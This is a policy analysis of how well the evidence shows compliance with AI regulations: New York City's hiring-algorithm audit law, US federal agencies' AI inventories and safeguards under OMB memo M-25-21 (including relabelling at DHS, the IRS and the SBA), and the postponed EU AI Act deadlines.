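US employment regulators may look more closely at a ratio below 0.8. If the auditor used only the data for job A, the employer could publish 0.9, and every calculation in the audit would be correct. The auditors said they would never do this. They would say so whether or not it was true, but the interviews are good evidence that it would be easy. In nine interviews, auditors called 0.8 a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients, so they do face a temptation to choose data this way.

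The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only calculated the ratios, while others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified that someone else's audit was sound. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit and considered it independent.

Auditors described benefits that no published ratio would show. One said that the audit left clients with a single document describing their AI system. Another said that such a document helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how the company used AI. These gains are modest, and the people reporting them sell the service. Job applicants hardly featured in these accounts. One interviewee said that applicants' needs differed from the client's and that meeting them was not the auditor's job.

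The study has biases. Twenty-five of the 42 invitations led to no interview, and auditors with something to hide had the most reason to decline. Some of the researchers had earlier filed comments on the city's draft rules, so they were not neutral about the law. The auditors' accounts of invented data in their own trade are still hard to dismiss, because auditors gain nothing by giving them.

Some newer work on AI compliance comes from inside that trade. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, draw on audits they collected and on building software to help employers comply with the New York law. They also name data reliability as a problem. Their firm, Eticas.ai, has an interest in selling the solution, but Groves and colleagues, who had no product to sell, heard about the same problem from their interviewees.

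### Why a company's word that it is ready proves little

Consultancies and software vendors often ask companies whether they are ready for the next AI law. The resulting percentages are weaker evidence of compliance than a completed form, because companies don't have to show anything to support their answers.

When a respondent says that their company is ready, the answer proves little if unprepared companies give it almost as often as prepared ones. The same is true of a completed form. The respondent may also lack information. For example, a compliance manager may never have heard of the scoring tool that the sales department bought last month. Even a well-informed respondent at a Colorado company cannot be sure that it is ready for duties that the attorney general has yet to explain in rules.

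Companies have a reason to exaggerate their readiness, while a vendor surveying them benefits if its potential customers look unready. The vendor can do this without lying, by choosing a demanding definition of "ready" or by surveying people who came to its website for help. These biases may partly cancel out, but the published percentage doesn't show whether they do.

For its 2024 report, GAO asked officials at six agencies with relatively good security scores which practices had worked, then checked their answers with each agency's inspector general. Such checks are rare. GAO had to drop one agency because the inspector general noted inconsistencies. Six agencies are too few to give an error rate, but these were among the better ones, and their officials knew they were talking to an auditor. Companies' answers to anonymous online surveys aren't checked this way.

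Another weakness of professional surveys is that they collect beliefs about what works. In a survey by the IAPP and Bloomberg Law, privacy professionals ranked leadership support and staff training highest for reducing privacy risk, apart from security measures and IT. They may be right about training, but when Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly measured results in a different field, diversity training was among the least effective practices.

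Survey researchers would learn more by asking companies for facts that someone could check. Instead of "Are you ready?", they could ask "Which system did you last change or withdraw because of a test, and on what date?" An answer would give them a specific case to investigate, though a company without one may simply have good systems.

### When to believe a respondent

Interviews are most useful for learning about events that compliance records don't show. An employer that assumed half its applicants were women could publish the same tables as one that counted them. A list of the projects that a privacy officer opposed would omit any that the officer disliked but decided not to fight. Only people who were there can describe these events, and often they will do so only if the researcher promises not to name them.

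Interviews are better evidence of what people did than of whether it worked. An official knows that the audit findings arrived in November, but is not especially well placed to know how many break-ins the security programme prevented. The praise for FISMA from all 24 agencies is therefore good evidence that officials found the law useful, but much weaker evidence that it prevented break-ins.

Almost everyone in these studies had something to gain. Privacy chiefs were describing offices they had built to researchers who had sought them out as leaders. Auditors who complained about access to data would find their work easier, and perhaps more profitable, under a stricter law. These interests don't make them wrong. An official at the health department, which had just received a failing grade, suggested to GAO that inspectors general should be able to give grades between "effective" and "not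 effective". The official's worry that a public failing grade might encourage attackers is reasonable.

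## Records of US agencies meeting the April 2026 AI deadline

Most federal agencies have to publish lists of their AI systems, so outsiders can compare an agency's statements about the April 2026 deadline with its own records. Each agency fills in its own list, but auditors have since checked the information behind the lists at a few agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

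### What M-25-21 puts on the public record

By 3 April 2026, each agency had to document that its high-impact AI followed the seven minimum practices and be ready to report this to OMB. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and a plan for following the memo every two years until 2036. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department don't have to list individual uses.

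Some of the practices leave agencies a lot of discretion. OMB requires an agency to offer people an appeal "when appropriate" and a feedback channel "where appropriate". If an agency can't see the code or data behind a tool it has bought, it may test the tool by sending it queries, or it may give the vendor test data and collect the results, in which case the vendor largely tests its own product.

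Exemptions should leave a record too. If an official decides that a tool is not high-impact, although OMB presumes it is, the agency must publish a summary that gives the reason. The chief AI officer must renew each waiver every year. A pilot is exempt only if it is small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. Even then, the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable.

The presumption that AI is high-impact covers only AI that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can avoid it by arguing that a person makes the decision. OMB weakened that argument by stating that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it also said that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it, and it gave agencies no measurable way to tell the difference.

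M-25-21 replaced a similar memo, M-24-10, from March 2024. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the new memo kept many of the old safeguards, so agencies had about two years to prepare for them. The 2025 memo did not repeat an explicit duty to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

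Agencies had a poor record with earlier orders of this kind. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined two executive orders and a 2020 law on AI. They could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 requirements, and nearly half of the agencies they checked had published no AI inventory. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (2024), Tobin-Miyaji reported for the privacy group EPIC that only about half of agencies published their compliance plans for the 2024 memo on time. Both studies relied on public documents, so they would miss an agency that did the work but published nothing.

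### What agencies told FedScoop

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and looked at their inventories. The table compares the answers with the inventories for seven of them.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What it recorded in its inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Nine compliance fields filled in for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
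| Labor | It had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring protocols still in progress; independent review not complete |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its AI uses | One use relabelled as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use not yet fully compliant |
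| Energy | No answer | Two deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use | No risk labels |

Veterans Affairs did the most visible work. It filled in nine fields for each of 90 AI uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The entries are good evidence that staff went through the department's AI tools one by one, but weaker evidence that the tools are safe, because an official can fill in a field about testing without giving a test result.

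Labor's statement is hard to check. The department's previous inventory had no risk levels, so an outsider can't tell which of the uses it paused or ended had been high-impact.

NASA's inventory is more believable than its statement, because an agency that only wanted to look compliant would have little reason to admit that a review was unfinished. The EPA made a similar admission. M-25-21 required agencies to switch off any deployed high-impact tool that lacked a safeguard on 3 April, but the EPA told FedScoop only that it would take "any necessary corrective actions". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) responded in much the same way in 2014, when its auditors suggested shutting down systems without a valid authorisation.

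The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. Outsiders could not tell whether they lacked the safeguards or had only failed to publish. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which probably explains some of its delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept that excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

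FedScoop found very few waivers. In one, the Energy Department waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. M-25-21 did not require that review, because the department labelled the tool as not high-impact.

Waivers may be rare because it is easier to classify a tool as not high-impact. That classification needs no renewal and lifts all seven safeguards at once. A waiver can cover a single safeguard, but the agency must send it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

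### How a department can reach 100%

Suppose a department has 20 high-impact tools, and 15 of them have every safeguard. Its completion rate is 75%, and it then has to address the other five.

| What the department does with the five tools | High-impact tools still covered | Completion rate | What happens to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the missing safeguards | 20 | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | Falls if the safeguards work |
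| Retires them | 15 | 15 ÷ 15 = 100% | Falls, unless the tools protected people |
| Decides they were never high-impact | 15 | 15 ÷ 15 = 100% | Stays the same |
| Moves them back to a pilot | 15 | 15 ÷ 15 = 100% | Falls only if they now affect fewer people |

The rate reaches 100% in every row, so it doesn't show on its own whether a department repaired its tools or only changed its records. Publishing the number of tools removed from the count would help, but retired, relabelled and demoted tools would still need separate totals. Even then, a department could have legitimate or less legitimate reasons for each kind of removal.

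### Evasion, correction or a risk removed

An agency that relabels a tool may be evading the rule without changing what the tool does. It may instead be correcting an early label that staff chose out of caution, or it may have removed a real risk by changing or retiring the tool.

Energy's change looks most like a correction. The two uses were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, a kit for building custom assistants, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff who draft emails with Copilot don't usually make decisions about anyone's rights. The case for Copilot Studio is less clear, because someone could build an assistant that affects such decisions, and Energy didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

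DHS has many more AI uses to sort. FedScoop (2026) reported that the department listed over 200 in January, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. DHS updated that list months after the deadline, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of DHS, relabelled its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool as not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased what it had written about the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry. OMB's memo required a public summary of the reason, so the entry seems to fall short even if the new label is right.

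DHS did explain why it relabelled the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use with facial recognition to look for fraud in visa applications. It described the database as an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation may be wrong, but outsiders can at least dispute it.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, although DHS had reported that it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". OMB's presumed high-impact list includes tracking private vehicles over time in public places, so this change looks most like evasion. But ICE may really have cut the tool back to a small trial, and a monthly count of the plates it reads would show whether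 it did.

ICE retired two tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to go into hiding while their cases continued. The other was an AI tool for screening résumés that ICE had introduced only in January. If ICE has really stopped using both, the people the tools scored are safe from their errors. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped in the way ICE intended. If so, ICE might have dropped it even without a deadline.

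The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool that detected people in distress in the water. If the tool worked, retiring it may have put swimmers and sailors at greater risk, so the number of retired tools doesn't measure how much harm was avoided.

Only one tool moved the other way, when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, relabelled its "Answer Engine" as high-impact. If staff were only fixing honest mistakes, some tools should move up and some down. An agency that only moves tools down deserves a closer look, though a tilt towards lower labels doesn't prove evasion, since cautious staff would have labelled too many tools high-impact at first.

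Better records would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Evasion | The same staff use the tool on as many cases as before; the label changed close to the deadline, with no reason or a copied one |
| Correction | A dated reason that names the decision and who makes it; evidence that staff catch the tool's mistakes |
| Risk removed | A shutdown date; use falling to zero; no new tool doing the same job; fewer wrongful decisions |

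The best test of whether a tool is a principal basis for decisions is whether staff catch its mistakes. Agreement rates are a poor test because staff should agree with a tool that is usually right. In a hypothetical case, a tool gives officers 1,000 addresses, of which 100 are wrong. If the officers catch 90 of the wrong ones, they accept 910 addresses and are clearly making the decisions. If they catch only 5, they accept 995, and the tool is in effect deciding. An agency could estimate its own figures by checking a sample of addresses afterwards.

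ELITE, a DHS tool, finds addresses in records such as warrants. EconoTimes reports that DHS labels it presumed high-impact but determined not to be, explaining that officers check each lead before they decide what to do. Those checks would justify the label if officers regularly caught wrong addresses, so DHS needs evidence that they do.

### Checks without documents at the IRS

Relabelling a tool can eliminate its paperwork without reducing its risks. Auditors at the IRS found that some tools had missing paperwork, although staff said they had done the work.

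The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which independently audits the IRS, examined five AI uses. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of the five had documents describing how staff had tested it. Managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data for their AI uses. They agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

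If the staff are right, this is the reverse of symbolic compliance, and it fits Meyer and Rowan's suggestion that people may work carefully behind official forms that don't reflect it. But the auditors had only the staff's word. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of teams that run checks have no documents, compared with 95% of teams that don't run them. Missing documents then multiply the odds that a team ran its checks by 40 ÷ 95, or about 0.42, so an outsider who started at 50% should drop to about 30%. Staff testimony should raise that estimate, though not by much, since a team that had skipped the checks might say the same.

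The missing documents matter even if staff ran every check. A new analyst can't repeat a test that nobody wrote down, and if a tool starts picking the wrong taxpayers, an investigator won't know what data the staff examined. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS now has hundreds of uses for AI, so a sample of five is too small to show how common the problem is across the agency.

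The auditors also found that the IRS had not carried out all the required practices for high-impact AI. The IRS's own policy calls for independent reviews of every high-impact use, so at least part of the problem seems to be that the agency was not following its policy. The agency told the auditors that it would finish impact assessments for the high-impact AI it had deployed "as of November 2026". This could mean that it would finish the assessments by November or that they would cover the tools in use by then. Either way, the IRS was still running high-impact tools without finished assessments almost six months after M-25-21 required it to stop. It does not appear to have announced by early December that the assessments were complete.

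The public inventory also covers only part of the IRS's AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The remaining 61, or 48%, match the number of IRS uses that FedScoop reported in the Treasury Department's latest public inventory. There are good reasons to keep some uses secret, because knowing how the IRS picks returns to audit could help people evade taxes. But GAO also found the IRS's own inventory incomplete, so even officials with full access to it would not have seen every use.

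Staff cuts probably made all this worse. GAO found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. At the Agriculture Department, according to Will, one IT official thought cuts had made human oversight untenable, and MeriTalk reported that the department's auditors found it had put AI ahead of security controls. Both agencies had fewer people when they faced the new deadline, although defenders of deadlines expect them to bring money and staff.

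The IRS is no better at measuring how well its tools work. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the tax inspector general found the agency's chatbot data unreliable, which makes it hard to judge whether the chatbots help taxpayers. An impact assessment has to state a tool's expected benefit, and with data like these nobody could later check whether taxpayers got it.

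### A fraud pilot the SBA did not count

In April 2026, the SBA was one of several agencies that had identified no high-impact AI, so nobody could report it as late on the safeguards that such AI requires.

The agency's inspector general disagreed in September, believing that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot with the data company Palantir in January. SBA managers replied that the pilot did not meet the definition, although its model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory.

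The inspector general has the better argument. OMB's presumed high-impact list includes loan decisions and the detection of fraud against government services, and the pilot appears to fit both. The managers could reply that investigators use a flag only to decide where to look. That defence would be reasonable if investigators cleared most flagged borrowers after properly reviewing them, but not if flags usually led to demands for repayment. OMB let the managers decide this themselves if they put their reasons in writing. But the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact AI, so their view seems to have been only a response to an auditor's question.

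The exemption for pilots would have been a better defence for them, but it would have required a certificate from the chief AI officer and a limit on the pilot's size and length. In July the SBA announced that it was expanding its anti-fraud work with Palantir, which makes it harder to claim that the work is a small, short trial.

According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, GAO found that the SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. The SBA published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses that SBA officials said were all in early development. The agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a process for identifying high-impact AI. The inspector general will close them when the agency produces evidence.

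Without the inspector general's review, the SBA's record would have appeared free of problems. A deadline that applies only to tools an agency has listed gives it a reason not to look for more, and the agency may act on that reason without realizing it.

### Full entries and unknown performance at Homeland Security

GAO had pressed agencies for years to fix their inventories. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, it told 15 to add required information or bring their data into line with the guidance. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. GAO did not test whether the tools were accurate.

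The same January inventory included the licence plate tool whose safeguards were all still in progress. Honest reporting of that status is useful, but it shows that an inventory can contain what the rules require even when a listed tool lacks its safeguards.

The entry for Mobile Fortify shows that a full entry can reveal little. ICE agents use this app to photograph people and confirm their identity by matching faces and fingerprints against databases. ICE states in the inventory that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to CBP. Asked whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered that it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols", but it gave no monitoring results or error rate.

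The public would learn far more from the app's error rate, which the inventory entry does not reflect. If agents scanned 100,000 people, they would misidentify about 100 of them at a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, and about 2,000 at a hypothetical rate of one in 50.

In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Rachel Levinson-Waldman, who directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center, and Eoghan Stafford (2026) made the broader complaint that DHS and ICE had not met even the current administration's minimal standards for transparency. EconoTimes reports that their main point was the lack of detail about the risks and effects of particular systems. This doesn't contradict GAO, which asked only whether the information was present. Both writers are critics of the department, but anyone can check their claims about missing results by reading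 the inventory entries.

Some entries improved. ICE now lists a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, and Bowman praised how fully the entry described the vendor, the risks and the precautions. But the tool had been running since June 2025, a year before the public list showed it as deployed. TSA detailed the safeguards for Answer Engine but marked an appeal process as not applicable, which Bowman thought was wrong for a tool that could affect someone's freedom to travel.

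The public inventory may also leave tools out. An earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but left off the public inventory without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the inspector general had praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and surveying its AI, but had found 20 areas that needed work.

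A new DHS directive on the department's own use of AI took effect in September 2026. It keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on predicting people's emotions or future behaviour. But *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans. Bowman objected that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date, and does not have to be disclosed to Congress or the public. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so DHS presumably has to report any waiver of M-25-21's seven safeguards to OMB and renew it every year. But OMB's rule on publishing waivers covers only those safeguards, and the bans are in the department's own directive, so if the chief AI officer waived a ban, the next public inventory might not show it.

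## Checks on employers under New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its hiring-algorithm law, since July 2023. It's hard to tell how many employers obey it because an employer can decide, without telling anyone, that the law doesn't cover its software. A federal agency, by contrast, has to publish its reason for deciding that a presumed high-impact AI tool isn't high-impact.

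### Which tools count

The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The rule that explains the law, reprinted in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), defines that phrase narrowly. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

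Suppose two employers score applicants with the same software but use different formulas:

| | Weight of the software's score | Weight of the interview | Weight of experience | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Employer B | 30% | 35% | 35% | No |

Any bias in the software affects applicants at both companies, but only employer A needs an audit. Employer A could avoid the requirement by changing a formula that nobody outside the company sees.

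Before using a covered tool, an employer must publish on its website a summary of the tool's yearly bias audit, with results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used a tool without the required audit every day for a year could be fined about $547,000.

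The law's original start date was 1 January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received so many comments on its draft rules that it postponed enforcement to 15 April, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). It issued the final rules on 6 April and postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, according to Law and the Workplace's *NYC Set to Enforce Law to Regulate Use of Automated Hiring Tools* (2023). Employers therefore had three months between the final rules and enforcement, whereas employers in Colorado may have none.

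### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students had found and removed documents of the wrong kind.

Students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages. They found two of the audits only because the employers replied to an email, so an ordinary applicant would probably have missed them.

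The 5% is not a good estimate for employers in general. The researchers drew their sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the figure. The 3% may be too low, because the students did not apply for any jobs and could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Failing to find an employer's audit also doesn't prove a violation. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may be waiting for an auditor, or keeping a finished audit private. It may also have sent its notice by email or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these break the law and others don't, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

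Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had a covered tool, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 audits. If 20 employers had one, 90% complied with the audit rule, but if 180 did, only 10% complied.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible mostly waited for complaints. It received two in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company.

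To find out why there were so few complaints, the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reported that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Lost calls explain only part of why so few complaints arrived. If the hotline also lost three-quarters of the real complaints, the two it received would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. The bigger obstacle is probably that applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and they are least likely to find out when an employer breaks the law by sending no notice.

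The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. Still, the large gap suggests that the department's reviews were superficial. Its staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

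The way the city chose the 32 companies is a more serious weakness. It took them from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled. An employer that had published nothing could not appear on these lists, so the city inspected only employers that had made some visible effort to comply. This gives an employer that is hesitant to publish an audit another reason not to.

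The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

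Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that audits hiring tools and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings matches theirs.

### What has changed since

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the longest-running count of published audits, and it goes up to early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one.

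Of the 44 reports, 25 dated from 2023. Only 13 of those were followed by a 2024 report, although the law requires a new audit every year while the tool is in use. About six other 2024 reports had no predecessor, so publication hardly spread after the first deadline. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and some audits from late 2023 had not yet expired when the search ended. Employers also sometimes posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

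Some of the published audits provided no assurance. The rules let an auditor use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Such scores come out about equal for every group, so the audit could hardly have found bias.

In January 2026, under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the department that enforces the law got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing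 existing laws.

The department can punish employers heavily in other fields. It won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. It also reached a settlement of over $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and it uses monthly reports to catch new minimum pay violations. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review, describes both cases but does not mention the hiring law. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no confirmed case of the city fining an employer under Local Law 144.

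### Why so few employers publish

One explanation is that the law covers few tools. When Wright and colleagues contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. An employer with no hiring software would give that answer, but so would one that had adjusted its formula to avoid coverage. Some employers also seem to have misread the law. They told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that is not enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion.

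Weak enforcement explains why an employer that knows it is covered might still do nothing. If the chance of a full year's fine were one in a thousand, the expected cost of ignoring the law would be about $547. That probability is invented, but the record so far doesn't suggest a much higher one. Even with nobody fined, 14 employers had published audits within a month of the law taking effect. Some companies comply because their lawyers are cautious or because it looks good.

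Publishing can also be riskier than staying silent, because a lawsuit over an impact ratio below 0.8, the usual warning level, could cost far more than the city's fine. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These accounts are the most direct evidence of deliberate violations, but they are secondhand and don't show how many clients did this. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

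The published results fit this explanation only partly. Wright and colleagues found just nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, even though auditors had said that many tools on the market would fail that test. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. An audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

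1 − (1 − 9/386)²³ ≈ 42%

Many employers publish at least one unfavorable result. Fear of lawsuits may keep the worst results private, but not all bad ones.

The remaining possibility is that few employers use covered tools. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of the largest companies use software to track applicants. But much of that software may only store applications or schedule interviews, so many of those companies may not have needed to publish an audit. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs. The law changed that company's conduct without producing an audit, as M-25-21 did when agencies retired tools. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the company's human recruiters are, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

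These explanations can all be true at once. An employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to withhold its audit, is unlikely to be fined for doing so, and can say the narrow rule doesn't cover its software without anyone checking. Weak enforcement is the best documented of these explanations, and how much software the rule covers is the least documented.

The city could estimate how many employers use tools covered by the law by asking 100 randomly chosen employers for a list of their hiring software and the weight they give each score. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could do so. If only three of the 100 employers had a covered tool, the low number of audits would mostly reflect how few employers needed one, and the council would have to decide whether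 a law that reaches so few tools is worth keeping. If 40 had one, the city would know that most of those 40 were breaking the law.

### No measure of who gets hired

No published study seems to have measured whether Local Law 144 changed whom employers hire. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Each audit gives results for one tool at one company, and companies that published no audit provide no results for comparison.

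The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires officials to study how automated tools affect hiring, but only for the city's own workforce. The officials must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

A better study would compare the people national companies hired in New York with those they hired in other cities, before and after July 2023. Even that might miss a real effect. If 5% of the companies had a covered tool, and the law raised the number of black women they hired by 10%, the average across all companies would rise by only about 0.5%. Ordinary year-to-year changes in the job market could easily hide a rise that small. The researchers would first need to know which companies had a covered tool, which the law lets employers keep private.

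## Early records under the EU AI Act and state AI laws

New York City postponed its hiring law twice before enforcing it. The European Union and Colorado have postponed much broader AI laws, and Colorado then repealed its law before it took effect. But the rules for developers of the most capable models started on time.

### Why the EU moved its main deadline

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The largest stage covers high-risk systems, such as software used to screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

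EU lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to public bodies that had fallen behind. The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to define what that means for a particular kind of system. Regulators will presume that a company complies if it follows the finished standards. But the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much.

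This argument is reasonable on grounds of assurance as well as cost. Edelman's theory predicts that companies and their lawyers will interpret a vague law to mean whatever they already do, and a deadline without standards would have encouraged that. But governments had two years to prepare and weren't ready either, which is less reassuring.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers had reached a political agreement in May, so the change probably surprised few companies. Until it took effect, though, careful lawyers still had to advise clients that the legal deadline was in August.

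The Commission first wanted to tie the start date to the standards. Once they were ready, companies would have had a transition period, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. A floating date would have guaranteed that the standards came first, but companies could not have planned around it. Industry experts also help to write the standards, and some would have had a reason to work slowly.

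### Who loses from the delay

In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions called on the Commission to drop its wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they saw as a rollback of fundamental rights. They argued against the delay on the grounds that people wrongly refused a job or a loan by an AI system in 2027 would have fewer protections because officials were late. The EU's data protection authorities also raised concerns about the delay in a joint opinion in January 2026.

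The delay also exempts some systems for much longer than 16 months. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to meet them unless its maker significantly changes the design, so a later start date gives companies more time to get systems onto the market under this exemption.

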